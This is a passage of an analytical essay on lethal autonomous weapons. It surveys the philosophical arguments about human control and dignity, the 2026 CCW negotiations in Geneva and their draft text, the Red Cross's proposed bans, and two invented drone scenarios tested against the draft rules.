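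Sparing the soldier in the drone example does not require mercy of this kind. The law already forbids killing someone who is surrendering, so that soldier needs a supervisor who notices the surrender. Mercy matters for enemies whom the law allows an army to kill, but it is probably rare in those cases. Heller cites figures suggesting that about 90% of American soldiers in Vietnam fired at the enemy in combat. Mercy also cannot prevent mistakes, which by one estimate caused 70% of the civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq. Soldiers feel anger too, and in a study of American troops, those who were angry were more likely to hit or kick civilians.

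However, a commander who already has live video and half a minute to decide can show mercy without giving up much, and a world in which nobody can ever spare an enemy seems worse in at least one respect. That is a reason to keep a human in charge where there is time, but a weak reason to forbid automatic defence against missiles, since the targets are not people.

Heller admits that the dignity argument can't be refuted, because people either accept its premise or reject it. They can still disagree about how much weight dignity should carry. The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser object to autonomous weapons on moral grounds, but allow that cutting civilian casualties from 10,000 to 1,000 might well justify using them. Heyns himself wrote in 2013 that if machines could follow the laws of war better than humans, there might be an obligation to use them. If such benefits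 can outweigh dignity, the case for a human decision depends partly on how accurate the machines become.

### If control ends at launch

These views differ most on weapons that nobody can stop after launch. Sparrow thinks control before launch is enough for weapons that behave predictably, because their users take a known risk, but that no amount of planning would be enough for a machine that truly makes its own choices. Sparrow accepts that human approval of each attack would avoid the problem for a while, but expects armies to abandon it because combat is getting faster, enemies will attack the radio link, and a country that keeps humans involved may lose to one that doesn't. Sparrow predicted the kind of jamming that led Ukrainian units to want drones without a link.

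Champagne and Tonkens, Schulzke, and Smith could all accept control that ends at launch, as long as someone has decided beforehand who will answer for what. They should probably also insist on a signed record of each launch.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take a middle position. Mark Roorda, a Dutch military lawyer, argued that commanders keep enough control if they follow NATO's targeting procedures before launch, because either the weapon then does what they intended or they are at fault for using it in the wrong place. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that a person can control a weapon from far away and long beforehand, but they object that a procedure can make a commander responsible on paper without ensuring that the commander understands the weapon. Wood, who defends control before launch, similarly requires commanders to understand the weapon.

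Heyns and Asaro have to reject such weapons whenever people are the targets, however good the planning, because a planner who authorises attacks on any soldier in an area hasn't judged the case of the particular soldier who walks into it. Their argument doesn't count against a weapon that attacks only uncrewed drones, and how far it counts against one that attacks tanks depends on what they would say about the torpedo.

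Heller thinks decisions made before launch are usually better than decisions made during an attack. Planners aren't under fire, and they have time to consult others and change their minds. This is a real advantage, as the Patriot and Vincennes cases suggest. But planners can be wrong even when they aren't under fire, as the American planners were when they put the school in Minab on a target list, and people later in the process may not notice the mistake.

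## The Geneva treaty negotiations: what human control states are willing to require

Diplomats in Geneva have spent years trying to write a rule about human control over weapons after launch. In September 2026 they agreed on a text that calls for human judgement and control over autonomous weapons, but in November they could not agree to turn it into a treaty.

### A forum where anyone can object

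The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Each of its protocols deals with a particular kind of weapon, such as blinding lasers. The CCW works by consensus, so any member can block a proposal. This gives countries building autonomous weapons a veto, but it also keeps them in the talks.

The alternative is for willing countries to write a treaty elsewhere, as they did over cluster munitions in 2008. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the Geneva talks, said in March that some might do this if the talks failed, according to The Straits Times' *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*. Such a treaty could be much stricter, but it wouldn't bind countries that stayed out. Its members could also leave, as some European countries recently left the landmine ban because of the threat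 from Russia.

In 2023 the CCW's members asked a Group of Governmental Experts to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument". The mandate, which appears in the United Nations' *CCW/MSP/2025/8* (2025), left open whether the instrument would be binding. The group met for 30 days over three years and worked from a draft, known as the rolling text, that in den Bosch kept revising. It adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, in time for the CCW's Review Conference in November.

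### What the November conference decided

Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, proposed that the conference open formal treaty negotiations, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) reports that nearly 100 countries wanted binding rules quickly, but that the United States, Russia and Israel were opposed. After all-night talks, the members instead agreed on 21 November to give the expert group two more years to develop an instrument by consensus and to recommend whether it should be binding.

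The conference's president told reporters that some delegations had objected even to the word "negotiate" (Yeni Safak, *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*). Russia seems to have been the main obstacle. Its procedural objections forced several formal meetings to be cancelled (The News International, *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'*, 2026). Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian summary, reports that diplomats told The Guardian the Americans, by contrast, had looked for a compromise.

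The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible, while the Red Cross called it a missed opportunity (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). Both descriptions are fair, because the group now has a mandate to write an instrument, which it lacked before, but any member can still block the outcome in 2028.

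Support for a treaty is much stronger in the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough to pass a resolution. Only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against a resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2024, according to Fakti's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons*. A year later, in *A/RES/80/57*, the Assembly urged CCW members to finish their text "with a view to future negotiation". In October 2026, 163 states in the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, backed a call to negotiate an instrument. Assembly resolutions aren't binding, but that many states could start treaty talks outside the CCW if they decided not to wait for it.

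### Which weapons the text covers

Paragraph 25 of the September report covers any combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life" and "without intervention by a human being operating the system". According to a United Nations transcript of the final day, in den Bosch explained before the group adopted the paragraph that it applies to systems based on what they can do, whatever their designers meant them for. On that reading, a ship's gun like Phalanx is covered if it can fire on crewed boats by itself, even if the navy bought it to stop missiles, though being covered doesn't make it illegal.

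The chair also distinguished between specific groups of targets and categories of target. A system can fall outside the definition if it attacks a specific group that the people planning the attack have picked out themselves, such as a particular formation. It is covered if they give it only a category and it works out which objects belong to that category.

The law professor Aurel Sari finds the definition too loose in another respect. Earlier drafts required the parts of a system to be "functionally integrated", but the adopted version requires only that they operate together. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Sari points out that armies increasingly connect many sensors, computers and launchers in a network, and different parts may find, check and attack each target. Any radar that could send data to such a network might then count as part of an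 autonomous weapon and need its own legal review, and it isn't clear that governments wanted this.

### What it asks of commanders and testers

The rules themselves changed a good deal in the last nine months of drafting:

- **Prohibited weapons.** The July 2026 draft banned the use of autonomous weapons if users can't anticipate and limit their effects as the laws of war require (paragraph 32). Some version of this ban survived, since Türkiye's delegate listed the paragraph among those containing the word "must".
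- **Commanders and operators.** Paragraph 36 requires human judgement and control, and the July draft listed four sets of measures for achieving them. Türkiye accepted paragraph 36 on the understanding that it doesn't require constant direct control, and that a weapon may act on its own within mission parameters a person has already authorised.
- **Targets, time and area.** The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's draft of December 2025, included limits on all three and a clause on deactivation. It also restricted attacks to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, but that restriction had gone by July.
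- **Testing and review.** The July draft called for testing in realistic and varied conditions, and required the functions that choose and attack targets to be adequately predictable and reliable. Paragraph 37 deals with legal reviews of new weapons.
- **Training.** The group had already agreed in 2023 that states should, when necessary, give operators appropriate training and instructions.

No draft specified a maximum area, a number of hours or an error rate. A commander who let a weapon operate across an entire district for a day would have limited where and when it could be used, but those limits probably would not have satisfied paragraph 32.

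The text became weaker in the final week. Three people told the Washington Post that American and Russian diplomats had removed the requirement that weapons be predictable and reliable, a reference to ethics, and a provision that a person check certain targets identified by AI before a strike, according to Fakti's summary of the report. Austria's delegate later complained of "important paragraphs deleted" and of late changes by a few delegations, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting. This supports the Post's account, although Austria named no countries.

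Deleting "reliable" would make it harder for a test overseer to reject a weapon. In den Bosch told the same meeting that the measures for reducing risk now depend on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and its likely effects in different circumstances. A drone that picks the wrong target one time in ten could meet that requirement, because an officer can understand that it has this error rate. Under the July draft, an overseer could have failed that drone for unreliability. Now the overseer would have to argue that its effects break the laws of war, and whether they do depends on where a commander intends to use it.

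### Judgement, control or involvement

In September 2025, 42 states declared that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text, according to the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2025). At the time, the draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". By August 2026, more than 70 states had taken the same position on negotiating (Stop Killer Robots, 2026).

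The 42 states did not all want the same thing. *Unity in Principle, Variation in Practice* (2026), published by the Lieber Institute at West Point, describes differences between two of them, Germany and France. Germany insists that humans make the decision over life and death. France would ban weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, but thinks measures taken during design, programming and planning can provide enough human control over "partially autonomous" ones. The two countries' positions by November are unclear, because Antena 3 counts European states among those open to a new protocol but also lists France and Germany among the opponents of a binding law.

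The United States rejects the word "control". According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), its delegation proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead in March 2026, which is close to the "appropriate levels of human judgment" in the Pentagon's directive. The Americans argue that no single threshold suits both a ship under attack by drones and a munition circling over a city. They also argue that fixed standards would handicap armies whose enemies ignore them, and that responsibility must stay with people whatever the machine does.

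The draft that the 42 states supported already allows for different situations with the term "context-appropriate", so the point that situations differ is correct but a weak objection to it. The real disagreement is over whether somebody must be able to affect what the weapon does or need only have thought carefully about using it.

Britain prefers "context-appropriate human involvement". It says it has no weapons that operate without it and doesn't intend to develop any, but it did not join the 42. Russia told the September meeting that human control matters, but that each state should decide what form it takes. It saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and said autonomous weapons could help armies comply with the law. A treaty requiring human control would add very little if every state chose its own form of control.

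China welcomed the September report and was reportedly open to a new protocol in November. This position may require China to give up little. In a 2022 working paper, it listed several features of unacceptable autonomous weapons, including that nobody can stop them, that they kill indiscriminately and that they evolve beyond what humans expect. If a weapon must have all of these features to count, a ban would cover hardly any weapon an army would want to buy, and would probably allow the drones tested near Bakhmut.

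### Does the phrase do any work?

Negotiators dropped the word "meaningful" from their main formula some time ago. A side event at the September session had "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title (UNODA, 2026). One good reason for dropping the word is that governments with very different policies can all claim to meet the standard. Britain rejects a fixed threshold but says its flexible approach must still result in meaningful human control. The European Defence Fund makes such control a condition of funding. Official descriptions of a planned European fighter aircraft say the highly autonomous drones flying beside it will remain under meaningful human control. The word may also reassure people who ought to be worried, since calling an approval meaningful suggests that somebody has checked what the approver could see.

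"Context-appropriate" has much the same problem, because somebody has to decide what the context requires. Defenders of both phrases can reasonably reply that the laws of war already rely on vague words such as "feasible" and "excessive", which lawyers have learned to apply. But for now the people working out what control means for autonomous weapons are mostly the armed forces that use them. A list of specific measures probably helps more than a better adjective, and in August the ICRC urged states to keep the detail in paragraph 36.

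A more fundamental objection is that any such phrase is unnecessary, because distinction, proportionality and precautions already require human judgement. A commander who can't make those judgements therefore may not attack. Türkiye put on record that references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard. American officials likewise say that existing law requires human judgement where it matters most.

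But American officials also say that a control standard isn't required by existing law and could restrict legitimate military operations. If so, the standard would add something to existing law. They may think the addition is a bad one, but that is a different argument and has to be made weapon by weapon. A requirement that slowed down missile defence could get a ship's crew killed, whereas the same requirement might hardly hinder an army using a drone to hunt people on foot.

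Even a rule that only repeats existing law can be useful. A treaty could, for example, settle when an attack by an autonomous weapon legally begins. Austria wants to avoid a "myriad of national approaches". Such a rule could also matter for Türkiye and the United States, which have not joined Additional Protocol I, the treaty that requires legal reviews of new weapons. Türkiye stated that it would conduct reviews only according to its own existing obligations, which suggests it thought the new text could change them. According to a United Nations transcript, another delegation argued that human control is needed to determine who is legally responsible when the use of a weapon breaks the law.

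### The Red Cross proposal

The ICRC wanted to add two rules limiting what a weapon may attack. One would ban autonomous weapons that are "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile represents people. The quoted wording closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the landmine treaty. The other rule would restore the limit on targets to objects that are military by nature. The ICRC also wanted to prohibit weapons with unpredictable effects, which paragraph 32 already does in part.

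The ICRC worries about the danger autonomous weapons pose to civilians and to soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also worries that criminals, armed groups and police forces might acquire them, although human rights law lets police use force only as a last resort. None of these concerns depends on the dignity argument.

One drawback of the proposal is that a small garrison could not use an autonomous gun to defend itself against an infantry assault, even where no civilian could be present. Another is that the rule would protect soldiers on foot but not those inside a tank, even though the weapon could kill them too. Its great advantage is that a test overseer can check from a drone's design whether its target profile includes people, without relying on a commander's promise to be careful.

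### Two invented cases

Suppose armed drones are searching a town. Every six seconds, the software shows a supervisor a picture labeled "combatant", and the supervisor decides whether to press a button that makes a drone attack, which adds up to 600 decisions an hour.

In the other case, a commander marks a square two kilometres wide near the front and sends in a drone that has no radio link. For half an hour the drone attacks any military vehicle it recognises, and then it shuts down.

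| Rule | Approval every six seconds | Drone without a link |
|---|---|---|
| Definition (paragraph 25) | Unclear: covered only if the drones could attack without the button | Covered |
| Effects that users can anticipate and limit (paragraph 32) | Unclear without error rates | Permitted on a well-searched front, probably forbidden in a town |
| Judgement and control (paragraph 36) | Unclear: no minimum time | Probably permitted if control before launch counts |
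| Red Cross ban on targeting people | Forbidden if the definition covers the drones | Permitted against vehicles, forbidden against soldiers on foot |

Under this definition, the text applies if the army could switch off the need for the supervisor's button press, because the drones are then capable of attacking alone. Drones that physically can't fire without the button fall outside it, however little the supervisor sees. An army could therefore avoid the rules by building in such a button and having someone press it all day. The rules wouldn't cover the target lists in Gaza either. The ordinary laws of war would still apply, and an army that had time for ten minutes of checking would struggle to argue that six seconds was all it could feasibly do. But that is already true without any new text. The provision on checking AI-chosen targets might have helped, though a glance could have passed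 as a check.

Whether the text would allow the drone without a link depends on whether people can exercise control indirectly, "before the system autonomously selects and engages a target". According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, in den Bosch put this question to delegations in 2025. Türkiye's reading of paragraph 36 implies that they can, and France's position suggests the same. Austria says humans must always remain in control, but the text as Türkiye and the chair describe it doesn't clearly require control during the flight. A requirement that someone be able to deactivate the weapon could forbid this drone, unless its timer counted as a way to deactivate it.

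If the commander also let the weapon attack soldiers on foot, the result would depend on paragraph 32. The commander might anticipate the effects very well, as near Bakhmut, but would also have to limit them as the law requires, which means sparing the wounded. A government could answer that its software recognises wounded soldiers well enough, and outsiders would find this hard to disprove. The Red Cross's proposed ban would avoid this dispute.

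The two cases also show why the choice between "judgement" and "control" matters in practice. The supervisor can stop every attack but has no time to judge any of them, while the commander can spend a day judging whether to launch but can't stop an attack afterwards. America's wording, "good faith human judgement and care", is hard to reconcile with six seconds per target but could easily permit the drone. A rule requiring only the power to intervene would permit the supervised system but not the drone. Requiring both judgement and the power to intervene at the moment of each attack would forbid both weapons, along with automatic defence against missiles. Requiring them only at some point in the weapon's life might permit both weapons. States have until 2028 to choose, or to write different rules for targeting missiles, vehicles and people.
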